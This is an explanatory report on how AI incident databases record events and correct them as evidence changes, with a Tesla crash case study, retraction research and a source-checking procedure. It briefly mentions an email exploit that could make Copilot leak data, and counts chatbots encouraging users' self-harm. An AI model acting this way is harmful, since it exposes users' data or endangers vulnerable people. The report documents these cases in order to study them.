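# Keeping AI incident databases reliable as evidence changes

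## What AI incident databases record and how the facts can change

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an artificial intelligence system harmed, or nearly harmed, someone or something. It follows the example of aviation, which has long archived its accidents so that designers can learn from them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting one such repository, the AI Incident Database, in late 2018 because AI companies had no shared record of their failures and kept repeating one another's mistakes. Journalists, researchers and governments now both read and count these records.

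AI incident databases rely mostly on news reports, whereas aviation investigators have wreckage and flight recorders. McGregor gives two reasons why better material is scarce. First, companies have a strong motive not to write down how their products hurt people, because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the document in court. Second, governments have little tradition of treating software as a product whose harms they should track, and the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to authorities only for the most serious cases. The people who run a database therefore tend to learn about an event when newspaper readers do, with the same gaps and mistakes.

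### Who keeps the records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a source, and human editors decide what to do with it. The AIID's *About* page lists only two current incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the newest incident number was 1618 at the end of July 2026 and that 148 incidents had been added since the start of May. He also warned against reading such figures as rates. The batch has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, for example, because Atherton became interested in coverage of the election there and worked backwards through the local press.

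The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes the opposite approach with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Software collects news articles, groups them by event, and produces a summary, a set of labels and a paragraph explaining the labels. In AIM, an "incident" is an event in which AI led to harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it plausibly could. In mid-May 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page showed about 14,857 incidents and hazards combined, roughly nine times AIID's highest number.

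The quality of that automated writing varies. One AIM record from May 2026, about a meeting between Ukraine's president and the software company Palantir, is labeled an "AI incident" even though, according to its summary, nobody reported any AI-related harm. A Brazilian bank's tool for blocking scam calls got the same label on the grounds that it prevents harm. The OECD asks readers not to report anything in AIM as the OECD's official view.

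Two more repositories cover similar material. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) contains incidents and controversies that people select by hand from public sources. The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels AIID's records by type of risk, cause and severity. It collects no events of its own, so it grows only as AIID does and inherits any factual errors in AIID's records.

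The newest of the five is the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers AI agents, systems that act through tools and accounts as well as producing text. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records as of early September 2026. The curators searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a web page that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. The curators keep another 52 leads that lacked such support in quarantine and exclude them from all statistics. The quotation proves that a source made the statement, but Kumar and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed the event themselves.

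### Reports and incident records

A repository holds reports and incident records, which are easy to confuse. A report is one source about an event, such as an article, a court filing or a company statement. An incident record is the repository's own short account of the event, which editors or software write from one or more reports.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, strictly separate reports from incident records. A report's title, author, date and text should match the source. For the incident record, editors write their own title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and they list the date of the event, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever was harmed. If a second newspaper covers the same event, or a lawsuit follows a year later, editors add the new source to the existing record instead of creating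 a second incident. This is why AIID had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024, when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

Under the guide's governing principle, AIID records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and does not rule on every factual claim in them, which is why so many AIID titles include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". The guide uses a but-for test for the AI system's role, excluding an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If an event qualifies, the system is still only "implicated", and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to read that word as proof of a defect or of unlawful conduct by the developer.

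A database with two incident editors probably couldn't promise more. Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm and the technical details is unavoidable when the evidence consists of incomplete third-party accounts. Problems arise when better evidence becomes available later.

### A crash in Spring, Texas

On the evening of April 17, 2021, a 2019 Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and burned. Both men inside died. A Harris County constable told television stations that one man was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, with no one in the driver's seat, the Associated Press reported in *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021). The AP also reported that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on. But The New York Times called the car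 driverless in its headline, *2 Killed in Driverless Tesla Car Crash, Officials Say* (2021), and Fox Business wrote that deputies believed it was "a driverless Tesla on Autopilot". Autopilot is Tesla's name for a system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

Tesla disagreed. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the data logs recovered by then showed that Autopilot had been off. On an earnings call later that month, the company said that Autopilot had been off but adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and does not steer, had been on, and that the car had accelerated to 30 mph. Forbes' *Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021) added this second account as an update. Tesla also said that the steering wheel had bent as if a driver had hit it. The Forbes writer had considered the possibility that someone had been driving and had crawled into another seat after the crash, but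 set it aside as difficult and because the police reconstruction team had "better information".

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released its preliminary report on May 10, twenty-three days after the crash (NTSB, 2021). The owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat, with his passenger beside him in front. Investigators tested a similar car on the same stretch of road. They could switch on cruise control but not Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, and Autopilot needs both. The *Preliminary Report* says the road had no lane lines. The agency told readers not to draw conclusions about the cause yet.

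In an update on October 21, the NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats were occupied at impact and that the car had reached 67 mph in the five seconds before. The speed limit on that road was 30 mph.

The NTSB published its final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, on February 8, 2023, almost twenty-two months after the crash. The agency found that the probable cause was the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The driver's seat was empty because the driver apparently moved to the back after hitting the airbag, Fortune (2023) reported. Shepardson and Jin, writing for Reuters, quoted the agency's finding that the data showed "no use of the Autopilot system at any time" while this owner had the car.

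AIID lists the crash as Incident 337. Its *Incident 337* page gives the title as "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People", where ACC stands for adaptive cruise control. AIID's *William Varner* page, which lists the incidents that harmed one of the two men, had the same wording in April and August 2026. In early December, the machine-translated Japanese page, *インシデント 337*, still described the car as being on cruise control. The record is based on nine reports, all from 2021. Most relay what the local authorities or Tesla said, and none comes from the NTSB.

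So the editors avoided the first error, the empty driver's seat, and settled on Tesla's account from the earnings call. Later evidence conflicts with that account too. Tesla's figure for the car's speed under cruise control was 30 mph, less than half the speed the NTSB later took from the event data recorder. Newser (2021), in an update to its original story, cited Reuters as reporting that, according to the investigators, neither Autopilot nor cruise control was in use at the time of the crash. This is second-hand, and the NTSB's own summary of its findings does not mention cruise control, but nothing in the later evidence supports the title.

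AIID's description says that the car was "reportedly" on cruise control. This will always be accurate as a record of an allegation, but it is misleading as an account of how two men died. The guide allows editors to add a note about a later development, but the page for Incident 337 shows none. In April 2026 the record had one machine-made label from MIT's risk taxonomy, "overreliance and unsafe use". By December a second round of automated classification had added "lack of capability or robustness", although the facts in the record still dated from 2021. According to the page, no human had corrected the result.

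Searches in December 2026 turned up no record of the Spring crash in AIM or AIAAIC, which does not prove that neither has one.

### Five claims that can change separately

Much of the Spring record is still correct, including the date, the place, the car and the deaths. An incident record is made up of claims, meaning single statements that someone could check, and new evidence can overturn one of them while the others remain correct. Five kinds of claim matter most.

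1. Whether the event happened. Nobody doubted the crash itself, though the driverless crash of the headlines never took place. In other cases the doubt goes deeper. Kumar and colleagues discuss a paper with the words "real-world exploit" in its title, about an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. They coded it as a demonstration, because they found no documented harm to any customer.

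2. Whether AI was involved. In Spring the answer went from Autopilot to cruise control and then, it seems, to nothing at all. This claim decides whether the event belongs in an AI incident database in the first place.

3. Whether AI caused the harm. A system can be on and still make no difference. Even if the cruise control had been running, a drunk driver at 67 mph might be the whole explanation, and on the NTSB's findings the crash would very likely fail AIID's own but-for test. Disputes of this kind are common. Kumar and colleagues flagged the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Among the records in which an agent itself acted, the share with real harm could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how one settles the contested cases.

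4. How large the harm was. The death toll in Spring stayed at two, but the fire shrank. Early stories had it raging for four hours. According to Forbes, firefighters put it out quickly and then spent four hours pouring water on the battery so that it would not reignite. Harm can also grow for years. Paeth and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care, and there is no obvious date on which the harm stopped.

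5. Who was responsible. Early coverage argued over Tesla's safeguards and the foolishness of two men who would let a car drive itself. The NTSB's finding rests on the driver's speed and intoxication. AIID's record still names Tesla as the alleged developer and deployer of an AI system that harmed both men.

Labeling Incident 337 as a whole "confirmed" or "false" would therefore be misleading. The main points of the first and fourth claims are well supported, but the second claim is largely discredited, and so is the third, which depends on it.

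### Waiting for proof or publishing early

A repository could avoid most of this by waiting for investigators to report. Had it waited just twenty-three days for the preliminary report on the crash in Spring, Texas, it could have left out the claim that the driver's seat was empty and would have had strong reason to doubt that Autopilot was in use.

But few incidents have investigators, as the Spring crash did. Of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, and 18 under robots, vehicles and other physical systems. No agency publishes a finding of probable cause for a phone call made with a cloned voice. If databases waited for proof in cases like these, they would usually never publish, and the next company to build the same product would learn nothing. An early story can also describe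 a real danger even if it gets the event wrong. Forbes reported in April 2021 that a driver could leave the seat with Autopilot running, because the seat sensors and the cabin camera had no effect on it. If that was correct, it was worth knowing even if no one had done it in Spring.

Publishing early spreads errors along with warnings, and a stricter entry rule gives limited protection. AIR requires a retrievable source and an exact quotation, but it would probably have accepted the driverless account on the first day because a constable had given it on the record.

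The same problem has arisen in Katy, Texas, a short drive from Spring. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road there and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver said that automated driving assistance was on. AIM's record, OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026), is dated one day after the crash. Its summary includes the word "reportedly", but its title and automated reasoning do not, and the reasoning links the death directly to Autopilot. AIID's record of what is evidently the same crash is titled "Tesla Driver Reportedly Said Driver-Assistance Mode Was Engaged During Fatal Texas Home Crash", which will remain true whatever the investigators find. That hedge is lost, however, when people only count records. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) is still preliminary and subject to change. Both records are already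 in the counts, and if the Katy investigation takes as long as the Spring one did, the final report will arrive in the spring of 2028.

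## Why errors survive correction: research on retractions and citations

The title of Incident 337 still includes cruise control almost four years after the NTSB's final report on the crash in Spring. Science is a good place to study errors of this kind because a journal that finds fraud or a serious mistake in a paper can publish a retraction, a formal statement that readers should no longer rely on the work. The paper normally stays available, labeled as retracted. Since retractions are dated and scientists list the works they use, researchers can look up who kept using a retracted paper and whether they seemed to know about the retraction.

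### Citations after retraction

Researchers who cite retracted papers mostly don't seem to know about the retractions. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, started with all 7,813 papers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020. Citation counts can't separate warnings from endorsements, so they collected the passages in which open-access articles cited these papers. They found 48,134 passages, of which 13,252 came from articles published after the year of the retraction. Only 722 of those, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

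They counted acknowledgments generously. They searched the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side for forms of "retract" and "withdraw", looked for citations of the retraction notice itself, and checked the hits by hand. If an article mentioned the retraction once, they counted all its references to that paper as acknowledging it. They excluded citations from the calendar year of the retraction because authors who had already submitted an article couldn't have known about it. They will still have counted some articles that were submitted before the retraction but published after that year, and the search would have missed warnings in unusual words, but neither problem could plausibly turn 5% into a majority. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after retraction, which suggests that they were using them for the same purposes.

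In 2005, the medical journal *Chest* published a falsified clinical trial that appeared to support a nutritional treatment with omega-3 fatty acids. The journal retracted it in 2008 over false data, but authors were still citing it approvingly in 2019. According to figures that Hsiao and Schneider collect from earlier research, five of 112 citations after the retraction mentioned that the trial had been retracted. Thirty-five of the articles that cited the trial after its retraction described its methods or results, and those articles received 161 citations. In 23 of the 161, authors relied on information from the trial without citing it, so a reader could check every reference in such an article for retractions and find nothing wrong.

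Errors survive partly because the warning is hard to see. In 2020, only one of eight databases reliably led readers to the text of that trial's retraction notice. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that 22 of the 120 retracted papers it sampled had no clear retraction label on any public version.

More recent work mostly supports these findings. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) describes an "attention escape", in which the damage from a retracted paper comes late and falls more heavily on papers that cite it indirectly. It measures damage by citations, which show exposure to a bad result more than any proven consequence. Avery Orrall reported for the news site Retraction Watch on a follow-up study of one researcher's suspect trials, which were spread across 65 journals. Other scientists kept citing the trials whatever the journals'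 editors did. The researchers who did the study think this would hold elsewhere, but Jodi Schneider, the co-author of the PubMed study, is less convinced.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a 2024 review, counts 6,327 citations after retraction. Of the retracted articles that were ever cited, about 30% had more citations after retraction than before. This before-and-after comparison makes retraction look less effective than it is, because a paper retracted within a year has had little time to collect citations beforehand. The fair comparison is with similar papers that were not retracted.

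Memon, West and O'Connor (2026), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers to 651,829 others from the same year, journal and field that had exactly as many citations up to the year of retraction. They then counted citations over the next five years. They expected retraction to work better on famous papers because of a simple model of gossip. In the model, people take an interest in a correction only after they have heard the false finding, since it means little to them otherwise. News of a retraction therefore spreads well where many people already believe the finding and dies out where few do.

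The data mostly fit. The more citations a paper had before retraction, the more it lost afterwards compared with its matches. This is partly arithmetic, since a paper with 100 expected citations can lose more than a paper with two, so Memon and colleagues also measured the loss in proportion. The evidence for a larger proportional loss is weaker. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than papers with one to eight, but the middle group did not differ clearly from either, and papers with no earlier citations did not fit the pattern. Retractions of highly cited papers also drew more attention online.

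The extreme case is Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and all of it in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38.2% of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 documented the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 71.7% documented the partial or full retraction. At the opposite extreme, Hsiao and Schneider list a study of 54 retracted papers on a radiology technique, in which six of 559 citations acknowledged the retraction. So almost no corrections become news, but those that do can reach people.

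Old errors eventually drop out of use. By 2018, about half or fewer of the papers retracted before 2014 were still being cited. But papers that were never retracted are also cited less as they age, so much of the decline is probably due to forgetting rather than retraction.

### Attention before and after retraction

Citations only show how other scientists use a paper. For *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked mentions in news outlets, blogs, social media and reference sites such as Wikipedia. They matched each of 3,851 retracted papers with five comparison papers from the same journal, published around the same time, with a similar number of authors of similar prominence, and tracked mentions of all these papers.

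In the six months after publication, papers that journals later retracted got more attention in the news and on Twitter than the comparison papers. The difference on Twitter remained after Peng and colleagues removed tweets that criticised the papers. Flawed results may be more exciting than sound ones, or attention may bring the scrutiny that leads to a retraction, but the data can't separate these explanations.

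Most of the papers had stopped attracting attention before they were retracted. In the last month before retraction, 93.6% had no mentions, and 80.2% had none in the last two months. Mentions surged again after the retraction, but they were mainly about the retraction itself. When Peng and colleagues excluded these, mentions of the findings fell no faster than before.

This result has more to do with when retractions happen than with how effective they are. A retraction can't reduce mentions of a paper that people have already stopped mentioning. The people who saw the finding when it was new have moved on, and most won't come back to it. Many papers never had much of an online audience. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports that over half of the retracted articles it covers, from 2012 to 2021, had no recorded mentions in news or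 social media.

Peng and colleagues also found that tweets about the later-retracted papers were more often critical than tweets about the comparison papers, months before any journal acted. They suggest using such criticism as an early warning. However, they looked only at Twitter, and they had to label thousands of tweets by hand to find the criticism because the automatic methods they tried did not work well.

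### How weak claims gain authority

Errors can also become established when there is nothing to retract. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through every English-language paper in PubMed that discussed it. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers and 675 citations, and read each one to check whether it supported the claim.

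Of the ten most important papers with experimental data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Yet the supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence, even though nobody had rebutted the data in the other six.

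Greenberg then found that much of the claim's spread came from what he calls amplification, in which authors cite reviews and other papers that contain no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold and that of citation chains between papers rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews from a single research group lay on 95% of those chains. A reader who followed the references would find dozens of papers that seemed to agree but would end up at the same few experiments.

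Hedges also disappeared as the claim was repeated. One of the original papers had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later authors cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Nine of 37 citations for this part of the claim led to papers that contained no statement about the order of events. Greenberg found similar distortions in eight of nine successful grant applications that he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health, so they may have influenced funding as well as opinion.

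Greenberg then ran a simulation in which each paper that cited supportive evidence also cited the comparable critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became as central to the network as the supportive ones. He did not test whether the claim about beta amyloid is true, and he studied only one claim, so his results don't show how common the pattern is. He also did most of the classification himself, with a second investigator checking 17% of the papers. But others have found something similar. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes surgeons who believed in an operation and mostly cited one another, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness got two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the same kind of network analysis to claims about food and water, with up to 2,926 documents for a single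 claim.

The best-known example is a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980. They had reviewed the files of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

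In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) counted 608 citations of the 1980 letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters from around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers read each citation of the 1980 letter independently. In 439 cases (72.2%), the citing authors used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 cases (80.8%), they did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Citations rose noticeably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

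Leung and colleagues believe that this contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. A count of citations can't prove that, and the manufacturer of OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors itself. The count does show that four out of five papers citing the letter left out its main limitation. In 2017, thirty-seven years after printing the letter, the journal published an editor's note about it, CBS News reported. By then authors had already become much less likely to cite the letter approvingly.

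### A model of how false claims become facts

In both cases, only the evidence on one side circulated. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how this affects a scientific community. In the paper, a claim is "canonized" when people stop testing it and treat it as a fact. The model has four parts.

1. Prior belief. The community starts with some probability that the claim is true.
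2. Tests. Scientists test the claim again and again. If it is false, a test still comes out positive with probability α. If it is true, a test comes out negative with probability β.
3. Publication. Every positive result reaches print, but only a share ρ of the negative ones does. (Strictly, only the ratio between the two publication rates matters.)
4. Updating and stopping. Readers revise their belief after each published result, by Bayes' rule, as if nothing were missing. Once belief passes an upper threshold they accept the claim as fact, and once it falls below a lower threshold they reject it.

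A published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and a published negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α).

Suppose that a claim is false, that the false positive rate (α) and false negative rate (β) are both 20%, and that readers start at even odds. Each positive result then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each negative result divides them by 4. Suppose also that the community accepts a claim at 90% belief and rejects it at 10%. One positive result raises belief from 50% to 80%. A second raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94% belief, and the community accepts the false claim as fact. In general, the community reaches a decision as soon as either positive or negative results lead by two.

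Now let ρ be 10%. Of every 100 tests of the false claim, 20 come out positive by mistake and 80 come out negative. All 20 positive results are published, but only 8 of the negative ones are, so 71% of the published results support the false claim. The next two published results have about a 51% chance of both being positive and about an 8% chance of both being negative. If there is one of each, belief returns to where it started and the process repeats. The false claim is therefore accepted with probability 0.51/(0.51 + 0.08), or about 86%.

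A natural response is to demand more proof. With thresholds of 99.9% and 0.1%, one side has to get five results ahead instead of two. The table shows the chance that the community accepts the false claim under each standard.

| Share of negative results published | Acceptance at 90% belief | Acceptance at 99.9% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 86% | 99% |

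The stricter standard helps a lot in the top two rows but makes things worse in the bottom row. When most published results point the wrong way, waiting longer makes the community less likely to reach the right answer by luck. Nissen and colleagues found the same effect across a range of settings. In their model, the remedy is to publish more of the negative results, and true claims are hardly at risk either way. In this example, a true claim is accepted more than 99.9% of the time at the 90% threshold when ρ is 10%.

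A value of 10% is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative. They presented another five negative studies as positive.

If tests are less reliable than readers think, for example because researchers try several analyses and report the one that works, even publishing every result may not be enough to prevent false facts. However, negative results may become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, because contradicting a popular belief is interesting. In the model, this greatly reduces the number of false facts but doesn't eliminate them.

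The model leaves out much of how science works. Scientists lose interest in claims, so many false ones may be abandoned without anyone accepting or rejecting them. Readers may know that negative results go unpublished and discount what they read. Nissen and colleagues also treat each claim as separate from all others, but a false claim accepted as fact tends to contradict true ones until somebody has to resolve the conflict.

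### What carries over to incident records

None of these studies looked at AI incidents, so applying their findings to incident databases takes some inference. People cite, count and build on incident records, as they do with papers. The MIT tracker, for example, builds on AIID's records. But unlike a paper, an incident record starts as an allegation, no scientist reviews it before it appears, and editors can change it at any time.

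The finding most likely to apply to incident databases is that corrections do not spread by themselves. Scientist or not, someone who has already copied a claim has no particular reason to go back and check it. A researcher who downloaded AIID's records last year is in the same position as a doctor with an old PDF of the omega-3 trial. The exact rate of 5.4% should not carry over, however, because many users of an incident database never write about individual records. They report how many incidents of a certain type occurred, and a count has no place to note that one of the records was wrong.

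Hedges are likely to be dropped from accounts of AI incidents too, as the title of AIM's Katy record already shows. Incident records may be more vulnerable to this than papers, because their accuracy depends so heavily on the word "reportedly". Without that word, the description of Incident 337 would be a false account of two deaths.

Incident records probably also suffer from late corrections. The NTSB took almost two years to investigate the Spring crash. That is close to normal for science, where Hsiao and Schneider found that journals issued 55% of retractions within two years of publication. News stories usually lose readers faster than research papers do, so the audience may be even smaller by the time a correction arrives. Reuters and Fortune did cover the final report on Spring, but Tesla is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A case of voice-cloning fraud against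 a pensioner is unlikely to get a second story.

The results of Memon and colleagues raise the same worry. If corrections spread furthest for famous errors, the obscure records that make up most of any large repository will be the hardest to correct. This is plausible but unproven for AI incidents, and even for papers the evidence on proportional losses is modest.

Greenberg's results apply less directly here. The authors he studied chose which papers to cite and left out the critical ones. A repository puts all its reports about an event on one page, so a reader can see the conflict if the editors have added both sides. Incident 337 is missing the NTSB's side. The resulting bias is similar, but it exists because nobody returned to the record, and an editor could fix it in an afternoon.

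The Nissen model needs the most caution because it assumes repeated tests of the same claim, and a crash happens only once. Nine news stories that repeat one constable's account are not nine tests. The model's treatment of missing negative evidence does seem relevant, though. A report that AI killed two people is news, but a later finding that AI was not involved gets much less coverage, if any. A repository that collects whatever the press prints will inherit that imbalance, and a rule requiring more press reports before accepting a claim could fail in the same way as the stricter threshold in the table. Without an estimate of how many such findings go unreported, the model can't be used to calculate how many incident records are wrong. A more useful lesson from it is to look hardest for contrary evidence on claims that people already treat as settled.

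The three differences between records and papers have mixed effects on reliability. A record that starts as an allegation is easier to correct in one way, because AIID's editors would only be updating someone else's story, whereas scientists are often reluctant to publicise their own retractions to protect their reputations. But the editors are also under less pressure to act, since "reportedly" keeps the old text technically true. Whether readers discount a hedged claim is a question for experiments on how people process corrections. The lack of peer review probably lets more errors in, although review doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since several thousand papers have been retracted despite it.

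Retraction research is mostly about whole papers, but an incident record usually needs only one or two claims changed. Wakefield's paper is one of the few cases here with a partial retraction. Before the full retraction, fewer than four in ten citing works documented the partial one. That might mean partial corrections are easier to miss, or it might just reflect how much more publicity the full retraction received.

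The biggest advantage of incident records is that they can be edited. A journal can't correct the copies on its readers' computers, but if the editors changed the title of Incident 337, anyone who followed a link to it would see the new title immediately, without a separate notice or publicity. The change wouldn't help people who work from downloads, old counts or another tracker's labels. The closest comparison is probably Wikipedia, which volunteers can also edit at any time. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) points out that much less is known about how such collaborative sites respond to retracted science than about how social media does. Incident 337 also shows that records don't always get corrected even when they can be edited.

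## Checking a new report and counting its independent sources

Because corrections reach so few people, it is best to catch an error before creating the record. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. An editor who had read only the headline would have recorded the deletion as an AI incident.

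Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found this case while checking 253 reported failures of AI agents against the most detailed source they could open for each, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account. Of the 253, 168 were confirmed as recorded and 76 (30%) needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish story, and seven remained unconfirmed. AI agents did the checking, and a person stepped in when no agent could confirm a source, so some mistakes probably went unnoticed. Still, wholly false stories seem to be much rarer than true stories with a wrong detail, so there is good reason to check each claim separately.

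### From source to record

The procedure below puts in order the steps that AIID, AIR and databases of armed conflict already use.

1. Open the source. The editor reads the document itself and saves a copy. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors not to rely on a search-result snippet, or on a citation, quotation or date from an AI tool, until they have opened the page behind it. Editors should also check whether the author states that AI was involved or only that someone suspected it.

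2. Trace each claim to its origin. For every important claim, the editor asks who knew this and how. A single article can take the time of a crash from the police, the speed from the manufacturer and the role of the software from a neighbour.

3. Decide which sources are independent. Two reports count as two only if their authors learned about the event by separate routes. Two newspapers that quote the same police officer count as one.

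4. Seek a primary document. By now the editor usually knows whether a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own account exists. Finding one may change the answers to steps 2 and 3.

5. Admit, hold or reject. The editor admits the report if at least one source supports the event, the AI system's role and the harm. A lead goes on hold if nobody can open a source for it, or if good sources conflict on one of those three points. The editor rejects it if there was no specific event or if AI had no part in it.

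An editor who can't put a doubtful lead on hold has to publish it or drop it. AIID's editors are supposed to pause when new reporting undermines a core premise, for example when a forensic report turns out to be forged. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes a more formal hold process at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that records deadly violence around the world. UCDP publishes candidate events every month and marks those its staff are still reviewing. Its yearly release contains only events they have finished coding.

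### Three rules for sources

AIID builds each new incident on one "baseline report", which need not be the earliest article. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates in this order:

1. A public primary document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a recall report, an official investigation or a company disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable address.
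3. A specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has.
4. A firsthand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

Editors should avoid articles that rewrite other reports without adding reporting, and screenshots or reposts that nobody can trace to their origin. Even a primary document is a poor choice if ordinary readers can't access or understand it. Between equally good sources, editors choose the earliest one without a paywall.

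Editors then check whether the source establishes that AI was involved, establishes harm, supports the date, is stable enough for others to find again, and is independent. To establish AI involvement, they look for a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a credible attribution. They must not guess the developer from a law firm's clients or from the visual style of an image.

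AIR requires a retrievable page and a word-for-word quotation. This rule covers less than AIID's questions, but it is easier to check from outside because anyone can open the page and search for the quotation. AIID's questions take more judgment, so two editors might answer them differently. For AIR, Kumar and colleagues prefer a page from the vendor, researcher, court or regulator concerned. If they can't get one, they may accept secondary reporting at medium confidence, as they did for 30 of the 487 records. AIR also has 52 leads in quarantine, its version of the hold in step 5.

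AIID's editors judge a source's independence mainly by its stake in the story, considering whether it is the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, a regulator, an opponent or a journalist. But a journalist with no stake may be repeating a company's press release, and neither AIID's rule nor AIR's requires anyone to record where a report's author got the information.

UCDP requires its staff to try to trace each report back to the witness, warring party or journalist it came from, and to consider why that person or group might misrepresent the violence. UCDP's data include one field for the number of sources and another for the origin of the information, with entries such as "police", "eyewitnesses" and "rebel spokesman". The second field stays empty if the staff could not identify an origin. If AIID had a field like this for each claim, its record of the Spring crash could show "constable"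 next to the claim about the empty driver's seat and "Tesla" next to the claim about cruise control.

Tracing takes time. UCDP employs full-time coders to turn about 50,000 news reports a year into 10,000 to 12,000 events. A small repository like AIID could trace only the claims that determine whether an event belongs in the database.

### Many articles, one origin

In circular reporting, several reports seem to confirm one another but trace back to a single origin. For example, a news agency sends out a story, dozens of papers print it, a blogger cites three of the papers, and a later article cites the blogger. The claim can then look well supported even if nobody lied. UCDP warns that people come to accept some estimates of war deaths as truth because they are repeated so often, although they often come from an unknown source or from one of the warring parties.

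The number of articles about an event is therefore a poor guide to how certain we can be that it happened. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in a March 2025 download of AIID, with from one to 58 reports per incident. An incident with 58 reports was newsworthy, but all of those reports may rest on one person's word.

Article counts also distort trends. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched AIM for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by a user in the United States. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, meaning articles about a general pattern rather than a single event, one individual case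 remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

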